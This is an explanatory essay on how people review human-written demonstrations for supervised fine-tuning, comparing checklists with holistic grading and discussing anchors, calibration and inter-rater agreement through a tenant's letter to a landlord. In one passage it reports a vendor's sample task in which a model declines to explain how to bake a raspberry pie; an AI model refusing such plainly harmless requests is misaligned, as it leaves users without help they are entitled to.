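# Reviewing human-written demonstrations for AI training when no checklist defines a correct answer

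## What reviewers judge, and how the work reaches them

A language model trained only on a large body of text can continue almost any passage, but it does not reliably answer questions or carry out requests. To make it more reliable, developers have people write responses to prompts, called demonstrations, and train the model to reproduce them. This stage is called supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. Somebody has to decide which demonstrations are good enough to use. That is fairly easy when a prompt has one correct answer, as a sum does, but much harder when the task is to write a letter or a poem, because two good responses may have almost no sentences in common.

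The decision matters because fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce everything in a demonstration, including any false statements or padding. The model assigns a probability to each token (a word or a piece of one), given the prompt and the tokens before it, and training raises those probabilities. For a prompt x and a response with tokens y₁ to yₙ, training lowers the loss, which is the sum of −log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) over all n tokens. This formula has no term for quality. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes this step for the chat version of Meta's Llama 2 model. Meta set the loss on the prompt to zero, so that only the written answers shaped the model, and went through the data twice.

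A small number of demonstrations can visibly change how a model writes. *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus* (Pęzik, Żarnecki and colleagues, 2025) describes the training data for PLLuM, a family of Polish models funded by the Polish Ministry of Digital Affairs. Early versions of these models wavered between Polish and English conventions for punctuating e-mails, and fewer than 100 well-written e-mail demonstrations corrected this. Presumably 100 careless ones could have taught the models the wrong conventions, though nobody reports testing this.

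### Writers, reviewers, vendors and customers

The writer produces a demonstration, and the reviewer accepts, edits, grades or rejects it. A vendor recruits both and sells their work to a customer, the AI developer that will train on it. Real projects vary this arrangement. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, some on the freelance marketplace Upwork and some through the vendor Scale AI, for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Their demonstrations covered roughly 13,000 training prompts. Meta bought demonstrations from vendors, found the quality uneven, and stopped at 27,540. The PLLuM project used no vendor and gave more than 50 writers employment contracts. Its training set held 38,106 items that people had written or adapted. People can read every item in a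 set of that size if the project pays for their time.

A demonstration may reach the reviewer as a replacement for a model's response rather than as text written from scratch. Scale AI's *SFT*, the vendor's documentation for its customers, describes tasks that each contain a prompt, a model's response, and a human-written response described as optimal. In the sample task, a user asks how to bake a raspberry pie, the model declines to help, and the writer's replacement starts with the ingredients. Raters can score the model's response for instruction following, truthfulness, factuality, tone, or other dimensions the project chooses. The sample record has places for the rewrite and a written justification, but it shows no verdict on the rewrite, so a customer has to look elsewhere for evidence that the rewrite is good.

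### A letter to a landlord

Suppose a tenant sends this request: he moved out six weeks ago, his landlord has kept the whole £900 deposit "for cleaning", he left the flat clean and has dated photographs, and he would like a letter to the landlord. The customer's guidance for formal letters contains a checklist, that is, a list of separately checkable requirements whose results decide acceptance:

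- The response is a complete letter, with a date and the sender's address (or placeholders for them).
- It states the amount in dispute.
- It is polite.
- It has no errors of spelling or grammar.
- It runs to no more than 200 words.

Response A takes 160 words and meets every requirement on the checklist. It expresses regret for the misunderstanding over the £900, says how much the tenant enjoyed the flat, and hopes they can find a solution soon. It doesn't ask for anything by a set date or mention the photographs, so a landlord could ignore it. Response B takes 270 words and fails the last line of the checklist, but it would work. It gives the date the tenant left, mentions the photographs, asks for either the full sum or an itemised account of the cleaning within fourteen days, and says that the tenant will otherwise bring a claim.

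The word limit here comes from the customer's guidance. If the tenant himself had asked for 200 words, Response B would have ignored an instruction from the person it was supposed to help, and the reviewer's choice would be closer.

Edwin Chen, who founded and runs the vendor Surge AI, makes the same point with a poem. In Lenny's Podcast's *The $1B AI company training ChatGPT, Claude & Gemini*, he imagines asking for eight lines about the moon. A reviewer can confirm that the text is a poem, has eight lines and contains the word "moon", but it may still be a poem nobody would want to read. Chen would rather know whether the poem has subtle imagery, surprises the reader and teaches them something about moonlight. He says some AI developers do judge poems by checking off the instructions, and he thinks they have worse taste.

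Chen also has a financial interest in this view, because his company, Surge, charges for quality and benefits when customers believe that cheap checks miss it. The Lenny's Podcast page for his interview, *The 100-person AI lab that became Anthropic and Google's secret weapon*, puts Surge's revenue for the previous year above $1 billion. His example is persuasive but contains no data. By his account, Surge supplements readers' judgment with thousands of signals about its workers, including keystrokes, answering speed, reviews, and whether a model improves after training on what they wrote. It also sells rubrics, which are lists of criteria.

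### Four jobs under one name

"Review" covers four jobs, and the landlord letters require all of them. A reviewer decides whether Response B goes into the training set. She may repair it, for instance by cutting 70 words. She also learns something about the writer, although one letter is weak evidence and several letters like Response A would be much better. Finally, she may conclude that the problem is in the guidance, because a letter that sets out dates, evidence and a deadline often needs more than 200 words.

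A reviewer who does one part of the job well can undermine another. If she trims Response B and passes it on without comment, the customer gets a usable demonstration, but the writer doesn't learn about the length limit, and whoever maintains the guidance doesn't learn that the limit is causing trouble. If she rejects it, the writer learns to write shorter letters, which may be the wrong lesson. A project that keeps only the final text and an "accepted" mark loses most of what the reviewer found out.

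A review's reliability is how far repeated or independent reviews give the same result. Its validity is how far the result reflects the quality it is meant to measure. A word count is almost perfectly reliable, since any two reviewers with the same software get the same number, but it has almost no validity as a measure of whether the letter will recover £900. The question "Would this letter get the deposit back?" addresses the right quality, but a reviewer who has been in a dispute with a landlord may well answer it differently from one who hasn't. Some reliability is necessary for validity, because a verdict that changes at random from one reviewer to the next cannot reflect quality, but reliability is far from sufficient.

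Even careful reviewers can misjudge what a user wanted, which limits the validity of their judgments. Ouyang and colleagues point out that their contractors had not sent the prompts themselves, so they could misjudge what the user wanted. The tenant, for example, may need a reference from this landlord next month. He might then have preferred something closer to Response A, but no reviewer could know that from the prompt.

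### Applying a rule and giving a view

Judgment-based guidance, unlike a checklist, states aims and gives examples but leaves the writer to decide what serves the user. A distinction from data labelling helps show what this changes for the reviewer. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways of asking annotators to label existing texts, for example as "hateful" or "not hateful", for use in natural language processing (NLP). Under the prescriptive paradigm, the dataset's creator writes one belief about what counts as hateful into the guidelines and asks annotators to apply it whatever they think themselves. Under the descriptive paradigm, the creator asks annotators for their own views and keeps the spread of answers as the result. A social media company training a filter on its content policy needs the prescriptive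 paradigm, while a researcher studying how opinions about hate speech differ needs the descriptive one. Röttger and colleagues consider neither superior, but they criticise datasets whose creators never chose between them, because the labels then neither record a spread of opinion nor apply one standard.

Quality control differs between prescriptive and descriptive work. In prescriptive work, disagreement between two annotators needs fixing, because either someone misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were inadequate and need rewriting. Agreement is therefore a useful, if noisy, measure of the dataset's quality. In descriptive work, the same disagreement may be an error or a real difference of opinion, which is what the creator set out to collect, and nobody can tell which from the labels alone. Agreement scores here can at best show how subjective the task is, not how well the annotators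 performed or how good the dataset is.

An experiment by Röttger and colleagues illustrates the contrast. They randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20, and each group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Group | Question put to the annotators | Further guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.90% | 0.20 |
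| Prescriptive | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.72% | 0.78 |
| Control | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | A short definition | 72.50% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa corrects raw agreement for chance. If P is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, kappa is (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), so 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Here, an agreement of 73.9% with a kappa of 0.20 implies that chance alone would have produced agreement about two-thirds of the time.

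Members of the control group were told that there were criteria and given a brief definition, but they agreed no better than people who had simply given their opinion, and they split over much the same posts. Only the detailed guidelines gave people a shared standard. The numbers can't safely be carried over to demonstrations, since choosing between two labels is a far smaller task than writing a letter. Still, a customer who only tells writers to be "helpful" should probably expect each of them to interpret the word differently. The kappa of 0.78 shows that 20 people applied the guidelines alike, which is reliability. It doesn't measure validity, which is whether the guidelines describe hate speech well.

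Checklists belong to the prescriptive paradigm, but judgment-based guidance fits neither the prescriptive nor the descriptive paradigm neatly. The work is not descriptive, because the customer does not want the writer's personal opinion of landlords and a letter can plainly be bad. It is not fully prescriptive either, because two writers can follow the guidance faithfully and produce letters with different openings, arguments and lengths. The reviewer therefore cannot treat disagreement between writers as a sign of error, as she could in prescriptive work, but the customer still expects her to find the faults.

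Even long guidelines can leave gaps, which annotators fill with their own judgment. Röttger and colleagues admit that creators can only approach perfectly comprehensive guidelines, and they mention that Facebook's moderators worked from 300 pages. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024), which proposes a different method of annotation, adds that annotators in prescriptive projects usually do not record which guideline they relied on for a given text. It proposes that they report the guidelines along with the label. Without that record, a reviewer who finds a mistake cannot easily tell whether the annotator misread a rule or no rule covered the case, so she does not know whether to correct the annotator or the guidelines.

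### What developers have documented

Three projects have described in some detail how they reviewed demonstrations, and each combined checks with judgment. OpenAI and Meta used much of their judgment to assess writers before those writers produced any training data.

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues screened candidates in four ways. They labelled a set of texts for sensitive speech and measured how often each candidate agreed with their labels. They did the same with rankings of model responses by overall quality. Candidates also wrote demonstrations for a small set of sensitive prompts that called for some nuance, and the researchers rated these from 1 to 7 and averaged each candidate's scores. Finally, candidates named the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers used soft cutoffs of 75% on the two agreement measures and 6 out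 of 7 on the writing, but made the final choice by judgment because the self-assessment was subjective.

The rating from 1 to 7 is a single score for the whole response. The project used it to assess writers on prompts with sensitive content, which are unusual. By the project's own tags, which changed over time and do not cover every prompt, only 0.9% of the prompts used for supervised fine-tuning contain such content. A writer who answers a hostile question about religion tactfully may or may not be good at other tasks, such as helping someone get a deposit back.

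Candidates for Meta's Llama 2 work took four tests. The first covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing style in 50 minutes, with a pass mark of 90% on its opening part. The second had 42 questions on sensitive topics and ranking answers, plus two written answers; candidates had to match Meta's criteria on 80% of the questions and score 4 out of 5 on the writing. In the third, candidates graded and ranked responses on 31 questions that members of Meta's team had already answered, and passed if they agreed with the team on more than 26. This let Meta check whether candidates shared the team's sense of quality without anyone having to put that sense into rules. In the fourth, candidates chose at least 6 of 18 prompts and wrote responses, which Meta's staff assessed by hand for production readiness; candidates needed an average score above 4.

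Once the writers were at work, Meta's process for single items looked more like a checklist. A team of content managers read the demonstrations and approved those that met four conditions:

- The response is consistent with the earlier dialogue.
- It follows the instructions in the prompt.
- It is free of errors in grammar, spelling and writing generally.
- It falls into none of the forbidden categories, which cover criminal activity, dangerous behaviour, abuse and sexually explicit content.

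If a response needed only small changes to its grammar, structure or style, the reviewer made them and approved it. If it needed major changes, the reviewer rejected it and wrote feedback. The reviewer also decided which changes counted as small and which as major.

Touvron and colleagues at Meta told their writers to be informative, truthful, relevant, clear and harmless, but the four conditions, as listed, don't cover truth or usefulness. Response A would pass all four. Response B would too, as long as the tenant had set no limit of his own, but nothing in the list would lead a reviewer to prefer it. A thoughtful content manager might still send Response A back because she thinks a letter that demands nothing hasn't followed the instruction to write to the landlord about the deposit. She would be presenting her own judgment as an application of the second condition.

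PLLuM's writers had degrees in linguistics or other humanities, or in computer science for technical tasks. New writers spent four weeks learning the guidelines, the whole team met weekly to discuss tasks, and a senior annotator with a doctorate reviewed every item and gave targeted feedback. Pęzik and colleagues did not compute agreement scores because, they explain, such scores suit labelling and rating, where the outcome is deterministic, but not tasks such as writing e-mails or long dialogues.

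The explanation is partly convincing. A score for how closely two writers' e-mails match would be meaningless, because no two writers produce the same e-mail. But two reviewers can reach the same verdict on an e-mail, so the project could have had a second senior reader review a few hundred items and counted how often both readers would have sent an item back. Without such a figure, outsiders know that one qualified person read everything, but not whether another would have made the same decisions.

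The PLLuM guidelines combine fixed rules with instructions that require judgment. A quiz must have at least five questions and an answer key. A formal text must include the date, the place and the sender's address, all of which a reviewer can simply check for. A response must not introduce facts that the prompt does not suggest, so a writer could mention the tenant's photographs only because the tenant had already done so. Writers must also be concise while addressing the prompt fully, and decide each time whether an answer about programming needs a concluding sentence. Reviewers have to form their own opinion on whether it does.

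The balance between rules and judgment also shifts during a project. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked contractors whether a model's output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because answering it required too much speculation about how somebody would use the text. They replaced it with narrower items, such as whether the output denigrates a protected class or contains violent content. Their form for rating model outputs eventually combined an overall grade from 1 to 7 with eleven yes-or-no items. A reviewer using a similar form for the landlord letters could record that Response B is the better letter and also that it is too long, without deciding what to do about its length.

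They also amended instructions that proved confusing and changed which criteria took priority. Contractors put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling the training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A demonstration that was right under the first instruction could therefore be wrong under the second, so a reviewer's verdict means little unless the version of the guidance is recorded with it.

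Developers seldom disclose even this much to outsiders. According to Pęzik and colleagues, developers of both proprietary and open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download) usually withhold their fine-tuning data. Their survey of twelve open-weight models found the data available for two, Dolly and OLMo, and partly available for Nvidia's Nemotron. They found an explanation of how people had produced the annotations only for Dolly and Llama 3.1. The survey covers models only up to about the beginning of 2025, and the accounts of InstructGPT and Llama 2 are older still, from a time when one developer could report a five-figure total for its demonstrations. Meta's description of its approval process lists the actions open to a reviewer but not how often reviewers took each one, and PLLuM's description omits how many items the senior annotators sent back.

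## Grading a response as a whole

Without a checklist, a reviewer can still weigh a demonstration's strengths against its faults and give it a holistic grade, a single number for the whole response. OpenAI used such grades, from 1 to 7, when it chose writers for InstructGPT. They are quick to give but hard to trust, because two careful reviewers can grade the same demonstration differently.

Examiners faced this problem with essays long before anyone trained a language model. Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American organisation that sets and marks large examinations, has published detailed advice on it. *Guidelines for Constructed-Response and Other Performance Assessments* (Baldwin, Fowles and Livingston, 2005) sets out rules for ETS tests in which candidates write or perform something instead of choosing among given answers. *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (McCaffrey,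 Casabianca and colleagues, 2021) adds detail on how to train and monitor the graders. Most of the steps in both works also apply to demonstrations.

### From scale to adjudication

A project begins by choosing a scale. Baldwin and colleagues advise using as many levels as graders can consistently tell apart, which for holistic grading typically means between four and ten. A customer for demonstrations also needs a pass mark, since it will either train on a response or not. For the landlord letters, the scale might run as follows, with 4 as the pass mark:

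- 5: The tenant could send the letter as it stands, and it gives him a strong chance of getting his money.
- 4: It would do the job, with a fault he could live with.
- 3: It is on the right lines, but he would have to add or change something important.
- 2: It is a letter about the deposit, but it is unlikely to move the landlord.
- 1: It is useless to him or would harm his case.

Descriptions like these aren't enough to keep grades consistent, because one grader's "strong chance" is another's "fair chance". The project therefore needs anchors, which are sample responses whose grades experts have agreed on in advance. New graders study some anchors with the grades showing and practise on others with the grades hidden. McCaffrey and colleagues want the anchors at each level to cover different styles and approaches, including some odd responses, because graders will meet those in real work.

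Variety among the anchors probably matters even more when the guidance leaves the writer free. If the only anchor at level 5 is a stern letter with a fourteen-day deadline, graders will learn to look for sternness and a deadline, which amounts to an unwritten checklist. Using two quite different letters at level 5 would make that less likely.

Some anchors turn out to be unsuitable. In one of McCaffrey and colleagues' case studies, staff flagged an anchor if fewer than 60% of graders gave it the agreed grade or if at least 3% of the grades were far off. An expert then reread it. If the agreed grade was wrong, staff replaced the anchor. If the response was on the border between two levels, they sometimes turned it into a training example with a written explanation.

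The next step is calibration, in which graders train on the anchors until they apply a similar standard. They read the prompt and instructions exactly as the writers saw them, grade a varied set of responses, and learn how their grades compare with the agreed ones. Then they take a test. In an example from Baldwin and colleagues, the trainee grades 50 responses on a six-point scale and must match the agreed grade on at least 25 and miss by more than one point on at most two. Somebody guessing at random would match about eight. The test allows many small misses but few large ones, so even ETS does not expect a qualified grader to match the agreed grade every time.

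During live grading, at least two people should read each response without seeing each other's grades. ETS assigns responses to graders at random and hides the candidate's name, school and region as far as it can. A vendor would hide the writer's name, her past record and any earlier reviewer's verdict, and would shuffle the order, since a decent letter looks weak after three excellent ones. A grader who has just admired a writer's poem may grade her letter too generously, which examiners call a halo effect, so a different person should grade the letter. Baldwin and colleagues warn against rewarding graders for speed and say a realistic day includes no more than about seven hours of grading.

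Finally, somebody compares the two grades. If they are close, their average stands. If they differ by more than an amount fixed beforehand, a third and usually more senior reader adjudicates. On the five-point scale above, a two-point gap would be a sensible trigger. A one-point gap also needs settling if it falls across the pass mark, with one grader giving 3 and the other 4. Baldwin and colleagues consider adjudication essential when an important decision rests on a test with only one task, and they generally advise against designing such tests. A demonstration is always in that position because it has only its own two grades, whereas one eccentric grader matters less to an exam candidate who writes twelve answers for twelve graders.

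The project must also decide whether the third grade replaces the other two or is averaged with them. In the same case study by McCaffrey and colleagues, the average of all three gave the most accurate and reliable score, though one of the three came from a computer. The grader who disagrees may be the only one who noticed something, and McCaffrey and colleagues caution that throwing out the odd grade is sometimes a mistake.

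### Responses A and B again

Suppose the customer has dropped its checklist for formal letters and now asks for the letter most likely to get the tenant his money, however long it needs to be. Two calibrated graders read both letters. The first gives Response A a 2 and Response B a 5. The second gives both a 4.

Response B averages 4.5 and goes into the training set. The second grader thought 270 words was a little long but still gave it a passing grade, so the difference between the two grades doesn't need to be resolved. Response A averages 3, but its two grades are two points apart and on opposite sides of the pass mark. A senior reader therefore grades it without seeing the earlier grades. She notices that the deadline and photographs are missing and gives it a 2. This lowers the average to 2.7, and the project rejects the response.

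The customer's original checklist had produced the opposite result. One invented letter can't show whether holistic grades beat checklists in general. The procedure took five readings for two letters, plus the time spent on anchors and calibration before grading began.

### Why careful graders disagree

The second person to grade the response wasn't necessarily careless. In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, Diederich, French and Carlton (1961) studied how much capable readers differ when nobody controls how they grade. They had 53 distinguished readers grade 300 papers by college freshmen of widely varying ability, using nine grades. The readers came from six fields: college English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives.

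No paper received fewer than five different grades, and 94% of the papers received seven, eight or all nine. These figures overstate the disagreement, because with 53 readers, one generous reader and one harsh one are enough to widen a paper's range at both ends. The median correlation between two readers is a better measure. It was 0.31, which is still low on a scale where 0 means no linear relation between their grades and 1 means a perfect positive one.

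Diederich and colleagues found that more than half the variation in grades was either random or peculiar to a single reader. The rest reflected substantial agreement on the general merit of the papers, along with some systematic differences. They used factor analysis to find groups of readers whose grades moved together, and attributed most of the systematic differences to five "schools of thought". The schools did not simply follow profession. Readers in each field agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with one another, so a panel of lawyers, for example, would not have shared a standard merely because they were all lawyers.

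An earlier and much smaller ETS study found less disagreement. In *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, Torgerson and Green (1950) analysed 20 readers' grades for 38 essays and found considerable agreement, with only three weak groupings that they thought might be due to chance. The two studies used different readers and different essays, so nobody can say why their results differ. Diederich and colleagues had also deliberately chosen a mixed panel to expose differences of opinion, as a first step towards reducing them. Haswell, in *Paul B. Diederich?*, argues that a later collection of Diederich's mostly unpublished papers calls for a fresh reading of the 1961 results. Those results shouldn't be used to estimate how closely trained graders with anchors would agree.

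The distinction between random variation and schools of thought is useful to a vendor because the remedies differ. Adding graders averages out random variation, but it averages out schools of thought only if the panel includes a mixture of them. If four graders all value tact, they will agree about the landlord letters, and a customer who wanted firmness will get the wrong ones.

### How many graders a response needs

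A simple model gives the reliability of an average grade. Give every response a true standing, meaning the average grade it would get from an endless supply of qualified graders. The spread of these standings is the item variance. Graders also differ in how harsh they are overall, which is the severity variance. Everything else, such as a grader's reaction to one particular letter or a lapse of attention, makes up the residual variance. If k graders, drawn at random for each response, work independently, then:

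reliability = item variance / (item variance + (severity variance + residual variance) / k)

This example uses an item variance of 1.0, a severity variance of 0.3 and a residual variance of 0.7, which are illustrative values rather than measurements. The typical error in the table is the standard deviation of the average grade around the true standing, in grade points.

| Graders per response | Reliability | Typical error | Reliability if only the order matters |
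|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.35 | 0.92 |

With one grader, half the variation in grades reflects differences between the responses and half reflects who happened to read them. Adding a second grader substantially raises the share that reflects the responses. Going from four graders to eight doubles the cost of grading and raises that share by only 0.09.

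The last column, which leaves out severity, applies when the same graders read every response and only the ranking matters, because a harsh grader then lowers every grade equally and the order stays the same. Severity does matter when there is a pass mark, since one harsh grader can push a whole batch below 4. A project can measure severity and correct for it as part of checking the reviewers.

Reliability depends on both the batch and the graders. Suppose a vendor has already removed its weak writers, reducing the item variance from 1.0 to 0.3. The same graders, grading as well as before, now have a reliability of 0.23 alone and 0.55 in groups of four. A careful vendor can therefore report a lower reliability than a sloppy one. A customer should consider this before requiring a minimum reliability.

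The same algebra applies to the 1961 readers. If one reader's reliability is r, then k readers have a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). With r at 0.31, two readers reach 0.47, four reach 0.64, and nine reach 0.80. These figures are rough, because 0.31 is a median and correlation ignores differences in severity, but nine readings of every letter would not be feasible for most projects. If anchors and calibration raise r itself, they can achieve the same reliability with fewer readings.

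### Reading an agreement figure

Projects that measure agreement between graders report it in several ways, and the numbers do not share a scale. Suppose one grader's grades are spread evenly over 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a second grader always gives exactly one point less. Five common measures applied to these same grades produce:

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0% |
| Agreement within one point | 100% |
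| Kappa | −0.23 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.71 |
| Correlation | 1.00 |

Exact agreement counts only identical grades. Kappa corrects for chance agreement but treats a one-point gap as no better than a four-point gap. Quadratic weighted kappa penalises each gap by its square, so small gaps lower it only slightly. Correlation, which the 1961 study used, is unaffected when one grader is always higher than the other by the same amount. Baldwin and colleagues distinguish absolute agreement, on the grade itself, from relative agreement, on which responses are above or below average. A pass mark requires absolute agreement, so a customer told only that two graders correlate at 0.9 doesn't know whether they would accept the same letters.

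Raw agreement overstates reliability when nearly every response gets the same verdict. If two graders each pass 90% of responses at random, they will agree 82% of the time, but their kappa will be 0. McCaffrey and colleagues note that agreement rates rise when a scale has few levels or the grades bunch together, whereas quadratic weighted kappa tends to be lower on short scales. A threshold taken from one scale can therefore be too strict or too lax on another.

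Published agreement rates for people judging model responses also need to be corrected for chance. Ouyang and colleagues reported in 2022 that the contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed about 73% of the time on which of two outputs was better. Assuming that two people choosing at random would agree half the time, the chance-corrected figure is about 0.45.

Li, Alshomary and Muresan (2024), in *Is ChatGPT a Better Explainer than My Professor?*, had three freelancers rank three replies at each of 104 steps of a conversation explaining a scientific topic. One reply came from a human expert and two came from GPT-4, one of which followed an outline of what the expert had done at that point. Two of the freelancers agreed at 0.42 on Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two people put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. This means they put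 71% of pairs in the same order, which is close to the InstructGPT figure. Agreement among all three was only 0.167, or about 58% of pairs if that is an average over the three pairings. Li and colleagues attribute the low figure to personal preferences about explanations.

For a study of automated graders, *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, Son, Ko and colleagues (2024) wrote 90 questions about Korean culture and knowledge and collected answers from 31 models. Fifteen people graded the answers from 1 to 5, two people per answer, with a reference answer and scoring criteria to consult. The two grades were identical or one point apart in 84% of cases and more than two points apart in 8%. Random grading would have put 52% of the pairs within a point and 24% more than two apart, so the graders did much better than chance, but the 84% is less impressive than it looks on its own.

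*ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) reports a preference rate that readers could easily mistake for agreement between raters. The paper tests whether a model notices needs that a user has only implied. In one part, the user has finished a task and the model should offer something useful based on an earlier detail. Human raters compared a model's ordinary replies with replies the same model wrote when it could see the scoring criteria for this part, and they preferred the second kind in 80% of 144 comparisons that did not end in a tie. If each rater independently had an 80% chance of preferring the second kind, two raters would agree on 68% of pairs.

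In one of McCaffrey and colleagues' case studies, an experienced pool of trained essay graders had a quadratic weighted kappa between 0.73 and 0.83 in monthly checks over two years. A positive correlation is always at least as high as this kind of kappa, so comparing these figures with the 1961 correlation of 0.31 doesn't exaggerate the gap. Training may not explain the whole gap, because the essays and readers also differed. None of these figures come from people grading human-written demonstrations under judgment-based guidance, so a vendor has to measure its own graders' agreement.

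### What one number can hide

The writer of Response A can't tell from a grade of 2 what to fix. Baldwin and colleagues accept that holistic grading may be the wrong method when the purpose is diagnosis. The obvious remedy is to make the grader give a written reason for the grade.

Li and colleagues asked the freelancers to explain their rankings. GPT-4's plain reply came first and the outlined one second in 35% of the rankings, and the order was reversed in 24%. Freelancers who preferred the plain reply mostly complained of wordiness, while those who preferred the outlined one often praised a follow-up question that drew the listener in. A developer could act on either reason, whereas the rankings alone show only which reply was preferred more often.

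Son and colleagues also required a written justification, mainly to discourage negligence. This didn't stop all of it. Many of the large disagreements came from graders who gave several answers the same grade after reading them very briefly. The hired graders took 150 seconds a grade on average and earned ten dollars an hour, or about 42 cents a grade. At that rate, grading 1,000 demonstrations twice each would take about 83 hours. Specialists would cost several times as much.

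Harfi and colleagues go further and require a rationale and a word-for-word quotation from the response with every score. They want an "auditable trail" in place of an "unfalsifiable holistic judgement". Their grader is a language model, but the rule would suit people too. If the second grader had to quote the sentence in which Response A asks for the deposit, she would find that there isn't one. The rule works less well for a grader marking Response A down, because she can't quote what it leaves out, so the form also needs a space for "missing". Written reasons may also draw graders towards faults that are easy to describe, such as a spelling mistake, rather than, say, a dull rhythm in a poem.

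Gardiner (2004), in *The Impact of Essay Features on Initial Impressions and Final Assessments*, describes critics' older complaint that holistic graders read superficially and settle on a grade from their first impression. Response A would benefit from that kind of reading because it opens courteously and contains no mistakes. Its weakness only appears at the end, when the reader realises that nothing has happened. Paying graders by the hour removes one incentive to skim, but the vendor then pays for the slower reading.

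Polish can also cover up errors. Baldwin and colleagues note that graders may be harder on word-processed answers than on handwritten ones, so presentation can shift a grade even in a well-run examination. Suppose Response B also confidently cited an Act of Parliament that does not exist. The letter would sound stronger, and a grader with no legal knowledge might raise it from 4 to 5. More graders wouldn't help if the citation impressed all of them. The reliability formula would count their shared mistake as item variance and give a high figure. The effect of length is harder to predict. Graders can mistake it for thoroughness, but Li and colleagues' freelancers marked replies down for it, although the outlined replies were only about ten words longer on average.

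A separate fact check deals with the invented Act. Someone with access to sources looks up each factual claim and ignores the style. Using reference answers, as Son and colleagues do, takes less work but covers only part of this check, and only for questions whose answers somebody can write in advance. A letter to a landlord has no reference answer. If each check takes ten minutes, 1,000 demonstrations need 167 hours, twice the time for the two grades. A project can save money by checking only the responses that have passed, or only the claims that would hurt the user if they were false. It then needs a rule for combining the fact check with the grades. A letter that cites a fictitious Act should presumably fail whatever its grade, but this rule reintroduces one checklist item.

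### Mistakes and tastes

A written reason also helps the adjudicator identify the kind of disagreement. Suppose the second grader wrote that she gave Response A a 4 because it asks politely for the deposit. It doesn't, so she has made a mistake and will probably lower her grade when somebody points this out. Suppose instead that she wrote, "No demand yet, but a friendly first letter keeps the landlord talking, and the tenant may need a reference." She has read the letter correctly but holds a view about landlords that the senior reader doesn't share, so pointing at the text won't change her mind.

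When a reviewer's reason for a grade is vague, the project can slip the same letter back into her work a few weeks later. She is unlikely to repeat the grade if it came from a lapse of attention, but she should if it came from a preference. A severe reviewer would repeat it too, but severity lowers her grades across the board, while a taste for gentle letters affects only certain responses.

If a grader makes a mistake, the grade should be corrected, and if the mistake recurs, the grader should be retrained. How to handle a difference in taste is less clear. Baldwin and colleagues expect graders to set aside their own ideas of a good response and follow the scoring criteria. That makes sense in an examination, where candidates deserve the same treatment whoever reads their work. But judgment-based guidance leaves some questions open, and a grader who answers one of them differently but reasonably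 hasn't broken any rule. The customer can settle the question by adding a line to the guidance, such as "a first letter about money should name a date". Or it can leave the question open and accept good letters with and without a date, and the model will learn from both.

Son and colleagues used a simpler method, averaging the two grades when they were within a point of each other and leaving out every answer with a wider gap. This was reasonable because they wanted to test automated graders against grades that people broadly agreed on. A vendor that did the same with demonstrations would lose those that a tired grader had misread, as well as unusual ones that one good grader loved and another disliked.

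## Whole-response grades and checklists compared

Holistic grading requires anchors, calibration and second readings, so a customer might reasonably ask whether a better checklist would do instead. The landlord letter's checklist had one bad requirement, the word limit, and left out the two things that made Response B useful, but somebody could fix both faults in five minutes.

### Can a better list settle quality?

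Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, argues that no list of criteria will be good enough for a large class of work. He discusses university assignments without a single right answer, such as essays, designs and client interviews. Many teachers grade these analytically, judging each of several criteria separately and combining the results by a rule. Sadler argues that analytic and holistic grading would give many works different grades even if markers made no mistakes.

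Sadler's first reason is that any list is only a sample of the possible criteria. Published lists for written work usually have 6 to 12 criteria, but when he combined several lists he had more than 50, and he could have added more. Any list short enough to use leaves out most of what can make a piece of writing good or bad, and the quality of some pieces will depend on what it leaves out.

Sadler proposes two tests for whether a set of criteria is sufficient. Nobody should be able to find or write an outstanding work that falls short on one of the criteria, or a poor work that does well on all of them. The landlord checklist fails the first test because of Response B and the second because of Response A.

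Suppose the customer now drops the word limit and requires the letter to ask for a specific sum by a specific date and to mention the tenant's evidence. Response A now fails and Response B passes. But a third letter could ask for £900 within fourteen days, mention the photographs, and add that the tenant would understand if the landlord preferred to keep some of the money. That letter would meet every requirement but undermine the tenant's claim. The customer could add a rule against concessions, but it would also fail letters in which a small concession is sensible.

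Combining the items also causes problems. If a project adds up scores, strengths can make up for any weakness, so a letter can pass on courtesy and layout without asking for anything. The customer's checklist avoids this by requiring a pass on every item, which Sadler calls a conjunctive rule, but then an excellent letter fails over one small fault. Neither rule accounts for items that affect each other's value. A threat to bring a claim is persuasive next to dated photographs and may look like a bluff without them. Six criteria produce 15 such pairs and 42 larger combinations, and the usual scoring form has no field for any of them.

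Sadler's reasoning is stronger than his evidence about what markers do. Many academics he talked to recognised the habit of deciding on an overall grade first, then adjusting the criterion scores to match if they add up to something else. He doesn't count how often this happens. He also excludes work whose quality consists entirely of performance on known measures, such as a technical solution judged on correctness, efficiency and robustness. A demonstration that contains a short computer program may be close to that kind of work, so a checklist might suit it well.

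### The complaint about unstated criteria

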